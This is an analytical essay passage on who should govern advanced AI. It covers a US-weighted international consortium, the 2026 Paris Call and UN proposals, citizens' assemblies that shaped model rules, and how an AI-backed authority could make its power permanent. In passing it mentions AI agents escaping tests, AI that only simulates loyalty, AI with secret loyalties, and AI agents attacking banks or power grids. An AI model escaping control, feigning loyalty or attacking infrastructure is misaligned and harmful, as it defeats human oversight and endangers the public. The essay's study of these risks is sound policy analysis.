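Intelsat moved from American control towards this position. In 1964 the United States had 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5% however many states joined, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, this additional requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

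The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%, and important decisions on the board usually needed two-thirds of the vote. But a proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their shares, so the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to block one.

| Arrangement | US share | Votes needed | Could the US block alone? | Could the US pass alone? |
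|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary decisions | 60.1% | Majority | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat 1964, important decisions | 60.1% | US share plus 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | Yes | No |
| Intelsat 1973, important decisions | 40% at most | Two-thirds, or all but three governors | Not always | No |
| MacAskill's plan, ordinary decisions | 52% | Majority | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill's plan, major decisions | 52% | Two-thirds, plus six of nine founders | Yes | No |

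Under MacAskill's plan, major decisions include when to release a model and what limits to put on its goals, such as a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. The United States would control all other decisions. If those included hiring and security, an American president could put loyal people in charge of both without an ally's vote.

Selling shares to companies could weaken the allies further. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Only the rule requiring six founders would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone. The treaty would need to specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of those with votes.

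MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so America's allies could wait for better terms. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to accept such an arrangement if its dominance in AI is growing.

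America's allies have more bargaining power at the start than they had in 1964, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips. The allies could threaten to withhold these machines from a purely American project. But that threat weakens once the United States has enough chips, so the allies would do best to secure their kill switches and voting rights before the project begins.

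### One project or several

Supporters of a single project argue that it would have more time for safety. Suppose a group of countries is three months ahead of China when the group's AI begins to improve itself. The group can pause for at most three months before losing its lead. Pooling its chips might extend that lead to a year, and its members would not be racing each other. Every additional project also adds a chance that someone builds a system with harmful goals.

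This depends on China not speeding up in response and on the project being willing to use its lead. Forethought warns that if politicians merge the projects to beat China, pausing may become harder to justify, even with a longer lead.

The other main argument for a single project is security. One project has fewer systems to defend and could draw on governments' best protection. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world and might attract serious attacks earlier. Governments could instead require several companies to meet very high security standards. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger reason to try.

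The main drawback of a single project is that it would have no rivals who could check it. Competing developers have a commercial reason to expose a secret loyalty in one another's AI, and users can switch to a rival. With a single project, the only people who fully understood the system might work for the organisation that built it.

Some of this competition could continue under a monopoly. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, while the project itself would be barred from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media. The monopoly could cover only the first, most expensive stage of training. These rules would limit the project's influence over the public, but governments would have to keep enforcing them against an organisation with better AI than their own.

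In an international project, other governments could replace rival companies as a check on power. MacAskill expects each member to insist on safeguards because it fears the others, and thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting this, a project under one leader would carry a 10% risk, while the chance that six or more of the nine wanted it would be about 1 in 16,000.

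The true risk would be much higher, since leaders influence one another and face similar pressures. A single leader could also ignore the vote and send soldiers to the data centres. But the example shows why several governments could be safer than one, as long as each keeps the practical ability to stop the project. MacAskill still lists concentration of power as one of his main hesitations when he compares his plan with well-regulated private companies.

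That comparison seems to favour several companies as long as they remain closely matched and governments can regulate them. A single project becomes more attractive if one company is about to pull far ahead, because power will then be concentrated anyway, and a treaty at least gives other countries some say. However, there would also be the least time to negotiate a treaty in that situation.

### Who signed the Paris Call

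Governments in 2026 were discussing much weaker arrangements. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council to set safeguards and make sure that no single company or country held the power of AI.

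The United States, which leads in AI, opposed any new global structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it in this way. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every country's right to choose its own technology and warned against exclusive blocs. In 1946, eighty years earlier, the United States led in atomic energy and proposed an international authority for it, but the Soviet Union refused.

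On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), though its list omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

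*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The signatories therefore included neither of the two countries that lead in AI, nor Google, the largest owner of AI compute.

The signatory developers promise to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company much discretion. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents.

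The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk and no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said it had no means of enforcement. Governments could enforce it by following Macron's suggestion to make acceptance of its principles a condition for selling AI in their countries, because a company that ignored it would then lose customers.

### The UN call of 23 November

Speaking in Barbados two weeks later, at the end of a summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year and establish credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and help for countries that could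 not carry these out alone.

Guterres described AI as the biggest transfer of power in human history, away from states and towards a few companies and people. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports his argument that only the UN, where the whole world is represented, has the legitimacy to lead the response. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and 111 of the countries that attended had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

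He told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build these systems must also be accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he cannot make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

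Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any country that buys a frontier model to be able to cut it off in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A small state could not enforce that condition alone, because a developer could decline to sell there. Developers would find it harder to refuse a group of states that all insisted on it. Cutting off the model would still not protect Barbados from an AI agent that attacked its banks from abroad.

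### How international bodies do on the four tests

Baruch's authority would have been the strongest, because it would have held the dangerous material itself, but the states it most needed to bind would not all agree to it. MacAskill's consortium might get the United States to join by giving it 52% of the votes, but this would leave the consortium strong against outsiders and much weaker against the United States. The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal do not currently compel anyone.

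Voters could hold the consortium accountable only through their governments. Canadians could vote out a prime minister who appointed a poor governor to it, but they could not remove the governor themselves, and they would have no say over the American governor. An American president who misused the project would still answer mainly to American voters and courts. The allies could shut down a data centre or refuse to unlock a model, but they could not remove the president.

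MacAskill admits that his small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to start. Kenya, for example, would receive about 0.06% of the shares if nearly every country were in good standing, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Kenya has an equal vote in the UN General Assembly, but it cannot use that vote to compel a company in California.

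The strongest argument for international bodies is that their power is easier to limit. A project that needs several governments' consent is harder to misuse than one that needs only a president's. A treaty with an end date gives members a chance to reconsider, but how long the body could rule would depend on whether members could still enforce that date. The governments would also have to stay independent of one another. If all nine founders relied on the project's AI for advice, as the fictional Oversight Council relied on Apex, their separate votes might offer little protection.

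Even a body that met all these conditions would represent people only through their governments. Many governments do not represent their people, and most of humanity cannot vote its rulers out.

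## Citizens' assemblies and public votes on AI rules

A citizens' assembly lets people influence a decision without relying on the politicians who represent them. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, much as courts choose juries. The members hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed governing AI this way in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023). AI companies and a few public bodies have since consulted people about AI, but they have kept the right to ignore the answers.

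### Choosing members by lottery

A Swiss assembly on AI met over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

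Only 2.5% of the people invited at random volunteered, and they were not typical. Among those who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education and 11% placed themselves on the political right. Among the volunteers, the figures were 49% and 7%. The adjusted draw lowered the university-educated share to 37.5% and raised the share on the right to 8%, or three people.

Organisers can correct only for differences they measure. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI, and the draw had no target for how many of them to include.

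The members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. Later they chose the issues that mattered most to them and wrote proposals. An assembly is meant to find out what people would think after studying a question, which people answering a poll have had little reason to do. Studying and discussing a question takes days of each member's time, so assemblies are usually much smaller than polls.

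### What a sample can represent

Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some view, and *n* people are drawn at random. In about 95 of 100 such draws, the share in the sample will differ from *p* by no more than the margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split. For 1,000 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would be about as accurate as one of 1,000 people from Switzerland.

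Small groups can still miss out. If a group makes up a share *g* of the population, then:

chance that it has no member = (1 − *g*)^*n*

For a group of 1% and an assembly of 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| People drawn | Margin of error | Chance that a 1% group has no member | Chance that a 5% group has no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 67% | 13% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% | 0.6% |
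| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.004% | Almost zero |

Stratified selection reduces the problem by dividing the population into groups and filling a fixed number of seats from each. If the organisers reserve one of 100 seats for the 1% group, its chance of having no member falls from 37% to zero. A group that makes up 20% of the population gets exactly 20 seats, whereas it could easily get 13 or 27 in a simple lottery.

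Citizens' assemblies cannot reserve seats for every kind of person. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and seven regions already make 168 combinations. Organisers therefore usually match each characteristic separately, so an assembly may have enough young people and enough people without degrees but no young people without degrees. A group that makes up 1% of the population also gets only one vote in 100, so the other members can ignore its objections unless the voting rules prevent it.

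### The 2023 experiment with Claude's rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried one such voting rule in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing between possible responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write a different constitution. A survey company recruited a sample that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

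The participants used an online platform, Polis, instead of meeting. It lets people submit statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no way to do so. AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a real choice.

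Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.38, which is below the cutoff of about 0.72. The statement would have failed even if group A contained 65% of the participants, in which case 76% of all participants would have supported it. A statement with 90% agreement in both groups would have scored 0.81 and passed.

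*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score does give a large minority something close to a veto, but only if the software identifies it as a group. A religious minority of 1%, spread across both groups, would not have had that protection.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and language.

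On political questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted the model to behave this way even if its answers reflected people's own beliefs less closely.

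In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. But it did not repeat the experiment when it replaced the whole constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote the new version with advice from Claude and a few outside experts. She argues that the experiment proved the method works and that Anthropic lacks only the will to use it.

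### What OpenAI accepted and declined

OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that a third of them lived in the United States and that all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI. An AI model then ranked the same responses using the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

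OpenAI's researchers used AI to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The reviewers declined two changes that participants had supported. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) identifies these as political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults.

Caution was reasonable, because a participant who approves of one political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending millions of them, each written for one voter. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses without weighing such trade-offs, but it did not go back to them with the wider concerns and ask whether they had changed their minds.

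OpenAI kept control of the decision on erotica. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company would allow it after all. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating because of technical problems and a new focus on business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The company had changed its position twice in seven months without asking the participants again.

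OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a change to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

### Assemblies in 2025 and 2026

The 40 Swiss members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term funding for research, and labels for work made by people. They also wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". But a university had convened them, so no public authority had to respond to the proposals, which the members presented "in the hope that they will be well received".

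California consulted many more people through Engaged California, an online programme open to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the strongest support in October was for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Participants volunteered, so the margin of error for a random sample does not apply. The state says the results will help guide policy, which leaves officials free to choose which results to act on.

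The European Commission has more experience with choosing citizens by lottery. About 150 citizens finished a panel on democratic resilience in November 2026 and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The panel covered several topics, including technology. The recommendations will inform the Commission's work but do not bind it.

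A worldwide citizens' assembly on AI is still a proposal. The organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly chose climate as its initial focus (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants international talks on AI to include similar deliberation.

If a citizens' assembly on AI is held soon, governments could keep citing its conclusions after they are outdated. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* compares it to a global assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait. Governments could have cited that conclusion for decades. An assembly on AI would need a date for reconsidering its conclusions, perhaps only a year later.

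### Input without control

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Lazar and Pascal explain in *AGI and Democracy* that this claims too much, because whoever accepts the input decides which questions are open and what to do with the answers. A company can ask the public how politely a chatbot should refuse a request without ever asking whether to build the next model. Once a company has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine the agenda.

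In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes weak and strong forms of citizen control over AI. In the weak form, citizens control how their own government uses AI, through published information, valid laws and a supervisor independent of the executive. In the strong form, they also control AI outside government, and can decide that nobody should use it for a particular purpose. Neither company's exercise offered participants anything like the strong form.

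Elected politicians can disregard an assembly too. President Macron of France promised a climate convention of 150 citizens that he would pass on its proposals unfiltered. When it delivered 149 proposals in 2020, he immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. The government and parliament later weakened others.

This problem comes from the terms on which organisers hold assemblies, and a law can change those terms. The Canadian province of British Columbia did so in 2004, when it asked 160 citizens, nearly all drawn by lot, to review its voting system. The government had committed in advance to hold a referendum on any new system they recommended. They recommended one, and it went to voters in May 2005 without politicians rewriting it. The assembly had real power over what voters decided, but the government had set the threshold for passing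 at 60%, and the proposal failed with 57.7% of the vote.

The German-speaking region of Belgium gives citizens more control over the agenda. Under a 2019 law, a permanent council of 24 people chosen by lot picks the topics for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar national council for AI could choose to examine military contracts or the pace of development, even if ministers preferred to discuss chatbots in schools.

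In 2016, Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendation, and the government called a binding referendum, though it could have refused. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018, as *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* recounts. The same essay observes that no AI developer requires outsiders to take part in amending its model's rules.

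A referendum lets everyone vote, unlike an assembly chosen by lottery, but it is more exposed to campaign spending. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with 59% of the vote. AI companies could afford to spend far more. An assembly can help by publishing a plain account of the arguments before the campaign starts, though voters may not read it.

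### Decisions that suit an assembly

Ordinary people can judge which risks are worth taking, but they can't find out in a weekend why an AI agent escaped from a test. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* therefore proposes leaving technical investigations to specialists, who can work quickly and keep dangerous details secret. Assemblies would set values and limits in advance and later review whether officials had respected them. For example, members could decide how much evidence of danger a regulator needs before shutting down a model. The regulator could then act within hours, and a new assembly could examine the decision a month later.

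In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a global assembly to help slow the race between developers and between states. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if everyone slows down, 0 if it slows down while a rival races, and 4 if it races, whatever its rivals do. It does better by slowing down if it believes there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will too, since 10 × 0.4 = 4.

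Landemore and Tang argue that a witness whom all sides trust could raise this confidence, and that evaluators hired by the developers cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and states might be more credible, but it would still need inspectors to tell it whether anyone was cheating. If racing alone were worth more than 10, confidence would not be enough.

### Deliberation run by AI

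Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can overcome the limits of assemblies with tens or hundreds of members by making consultation much larger. Landemore would begin with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then hold discussions with each other online, and after that local, national and global assemblies would revise the text. The result would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

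The technology for asking questions on this scale already exists. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But all of them were Claude users, and collecting more answers does not correct for who gives them. If half the population wants strict limits on AI and those people are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, two-thirds of the replies will favour strict limits, whether 1,000 people answer or 100 million.

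Whoever runs the AI could also steer the result. If a million people complained about AI in hiring, and half wanted a ban while half wanted a right to appeal, a summary that said people want fair hiring would be accurate but would leave out the demand for a ban. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Such a model might distort a summary even if nobody had told it to.

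Organisers could use models from several companies, since disagreements between the models would reveal some distortions. They could also publish the original answers, as Anthropic's partners and OpenAI did after their exercises. Independent readers could then draw 1,000 answers at random and count how many called for a ban. If the organisers had published every answer, this would give the overall share to within about 3 percentage points, however many people had answered.

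Replacing the people in an assembly with AI simulations of their views would be worse. A company could run a simulated assembly in an afternoon and repeat it with different settings until it got a result it liked. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise replacing people with simulations in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

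### Assemblies under the four tests

An assembly has only the power that the law gives it. British Columbia's assembly could put a question to voters, and a criminal jury can stop the state from imprisoning someone, but none of the assemblies or public votes on AI could compel a company or a government to do anything.

Voters cannot remove assembly members chosen by lottery. This matters less than it would for a president, because members serve briefly and have no re-election campaign to finance. The lottery also makes members harder to bribe in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. The permanent staff who choose the experts and write the briefing papers most need to be accountable. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that experts can capture an assembly unless it hears from competing experts.

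Assemblies do best on representation. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so it would have about seven members in a global assembly of 1,000, or 0.7% of the seats, but it would have only 0.06% of the shares in MacAskill's consortium. The seven members would be ordinary Kenyans, not government delegates. However, about 170 members would come from China, and organisers could not easily protect them or their families if they criticised their government.

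An assembly that meets for a few weekends on one question, with no army or AI workforce, is also very unlikely to seize power. The greater danger is that someone else will use its approval to make a power grab look legitimate. A government that wanted control of every data centre could choose the question, supply the evidence and then announce that the people had agreed. If the law guaranteed opposing experts and an independent lottery, a court could annul a result reached without them, but this would work only while the government still obeyed the court.

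## How a central authority could make its power permanent

Until now, rulers who ignored courts and voters have always lost power eventually, if only by dying. Advanced AI could remove even that limit. An institution whose founders sincerely wanted to keep people in charge would also pose this danger, because the powers it needed to restrain everyone else could also keep it in office.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether an institution could use AI to pursue fixed goals for a very long time. It assumes AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it does not assume superintelligence. It considers why past governments fell and whether the same causes would still operate.

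### Why past regimes ended

Other countries have destroyed some regimes, including Nazi Germany, which lasted 12 years although its leaders spoke of a thousand-year Reich. Better lives abroad can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see richer and happier societies in other countries. AI does not by itself remove these foreign threats, but a single authority over the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

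Death also brings change, because a new leader may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI system does not age, and its owners can keep copies in many places. But death may be less important than this suggests, since according to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

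New technology can shift a society's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think such shifts would no longer threaten a ruling coalition that was already far ahead and had unlimited loyal AI, because a new invention would be unlikely to let a powerless group overtake it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps eventually those of children.

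The last cause is revolt. Many revolts succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and AI soldiers might do neither. Close surveillance could defeat the rest. In 2022, chips that could probably match the computing done by a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person all year would have cost about $87,600. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the cost would fall to between $292 and $14,600 after ten years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

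### Keeping an AI's goals fixed

AI officials could also change their views, because they have to keep learning about the world. An institution could guard against this by storing the original version of its AI and running that version again whenever a hard question came up. It could also reset working systems often and have several copies vote on decisions. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of a wrong decision, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But voting does not correct a flaw that all the copies share.

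An institution that still feared change could ban the research or philosophical arguments that might cause it. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though they are less sure of this step than of the others. They conclude that an institution backed by a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

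This claim is about what is feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that its own founders could not later change, and rival powers might never agree to create one.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. It gives two reasons: AI agents can only simulate loyalty and may act against the regime, and automation creates a large population of resentful people without work. The first is a serious objection if alignment fails, but Finnveden and colleagues expect that failure to end with misaligned AI in charge, which would not give people their power back. The second matters only if resentful people can still threaten a state that does not need them.

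### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of ending each year. Then:

chance of lasting *t* years = (1 − *p*)^*t*

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% yearly chance of ending will almost certainly be gone in a thousand years, while one with a 0.01% chance will probably still exist. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, so the paper's conclusion requires removing nearly every cause of collapse.

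Removing most of the threats to a regime is not enough to make its power permanent. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, made up of 0.3% from conquest, 0.3% from revolt, 0.2% from succession and 0.2% from changing values. If AI removes every threat except conquest, the regime still has only about a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. One surviving rival could therefore greatly reduce the chance of permanent rule.

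Even someone who is quite unsure whether AI makes lock-in possible should take it seriously. They might think it equally likely that AI leaves an authority's yearly risk of losing power at 1% or cuts it to 0.01%. The authority's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then 45%, the average of its survival chances under the two rates. Averaging the rates themselves gives about 0.5% a year, which wrongly implies a 0.6% chance of lasting that long.

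The same formula applies to a free society. If it has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a permanent ruler, it has only a 37% chance of staying free for 1,000 years. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent.

### When the founders meant well

An international authority created to stop anyone from building superintelligence without public consent could train its enforcement AI to uphold its charter. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution meant, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. That would prevent judges from twisting the text, but the founders' Constitution also required the return of people who escaped from slavery. An AI that faithfully upheld the authority's charter would preserve its founders' mistakes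 along with their ideals, unless the charter let later generations change it.

Even a charter that required the authority to obey the public could fail. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to keep its power, obey a population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. Officials who believed that only the authority could save humanity from disaster might interfere with people's beliefs.

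A democratic origin does not guarantee restraint either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that the same choices, such as centralising data and relying too much on automation, can weaken accountability in all of them and leave safeguards that are only symbolic. The systems did not need to be advanced or even very accurate to have these effects.

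### Capture by insiders

Someone inside an institution can take it over without changing its stated purpose. The Soviet Communist Party claimed to rule for the workers. In 1922 Joseph Stalin became its general secretary, a post other leaders regarded as mainly administrative. The post gave him great influence over appointments, which he used to promote supporters who helped him defeat his rivals.

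Stalin's Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 killed around a million people, according to Forethought, and removed opposition from the party and civil society. Nikita Khrushchev later told the party that 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 had been arrested and shot.

Stalin needed years to fill the party with his supporters. In an authority that relied on AI, whoever chose and trained the systems could fill thousands of posts at once. The authority's charter might include detailed rules for electing its governors but very little on who approves software updates.

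### Emergency powers that never lapse

In the US, a temporary power can last for decades even when the law gives it an end date. Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under that law, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains.

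President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981. On 3 November 2026 the president extended the emergency for another year because, he said, relations with Iran had not returned to normal and the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981 (The White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026).

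The United States has been at war with Iran since around the end of February 2026, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026). The war makes emergency powers easier to justify now, but presidents had already renewed this emergency for decades before it began.

A president can renew an emergency with one signature, but Congress generally needs two-thirds of both houses to end one against the president's wishes, because the president can veto its resolution. The decision to end an emergency therefore usually rests with the president, who holds the emergency powers. Some emergencies do end, such as the one declared over Panama in April 1988, which ended two years later according to a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

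An AI authority could face the same temptation after an AI agent attacked a power grid. It might take control of every large data centre for 30 days, then keep extending the order because another attack would always be possible.

### Dependence on the companies it regulates

An authority could also become hard to replace because only the companies it regulates understand the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration long relied on Boeing employees for much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. The agency approved the 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a new control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The agency's acting head told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

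Boeing's influence weakened its regulator, but a company with similar influence over an authority with power over all AI could use it against rivals, for example by recommending safety tests that only its own models could pass. The international project that Forethought proposes would contract AI development out to one or more companies. The project's governors would need their own experts to tell good advice from advice that protected the contractor.

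### Pope's argument about regulation

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2023 debate on pausing AI that the technology favours central control even without regulation. Developers can choose everything an AI system sees, test it repeatedly, restore it to an earlier state and alter its internal workings, which no employer can do to a person. Advanced AI is also expensive to train, which favours rich organisations.

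Regulation could reduce or increase centralisation, depending on its design. Suppose the leading developers are all a year ahead of everyone else. A six-month pause that binds all of the leaders but no one else could halve their lead if the others keep up their pace. A pause that binds only half of the leaders would let the other half get six months ahead of them. Pope also tentatively suggests that slowing hardware progress would reduce centralisation, because large organisations have the most computing power.

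Pope worries most about a panel that decides whether to allow each new use of AI and can refuse for vague reasons, such as that a use isn't "appropriate". Politicians would compete to control the panel, and its staff would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment, because the panel would then be unnecessary. He would restrict it to narrow safety questions, judged by objective measurements where possible.

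This is an argument about how to regulate, and Pope thinks regulation may on average reduce centralisation, because countries that are behind in AI will probably regulate it less strictly. He also notes that AI is cheap to run once trained, which helps spread its benefits. His confidence that AI will be easy to control looks less justified after the escapes and intrusions of 2026. But if AI does turn out to be easy to control, whoever directs it will be even more powerful.

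### Expiry dates and rotation

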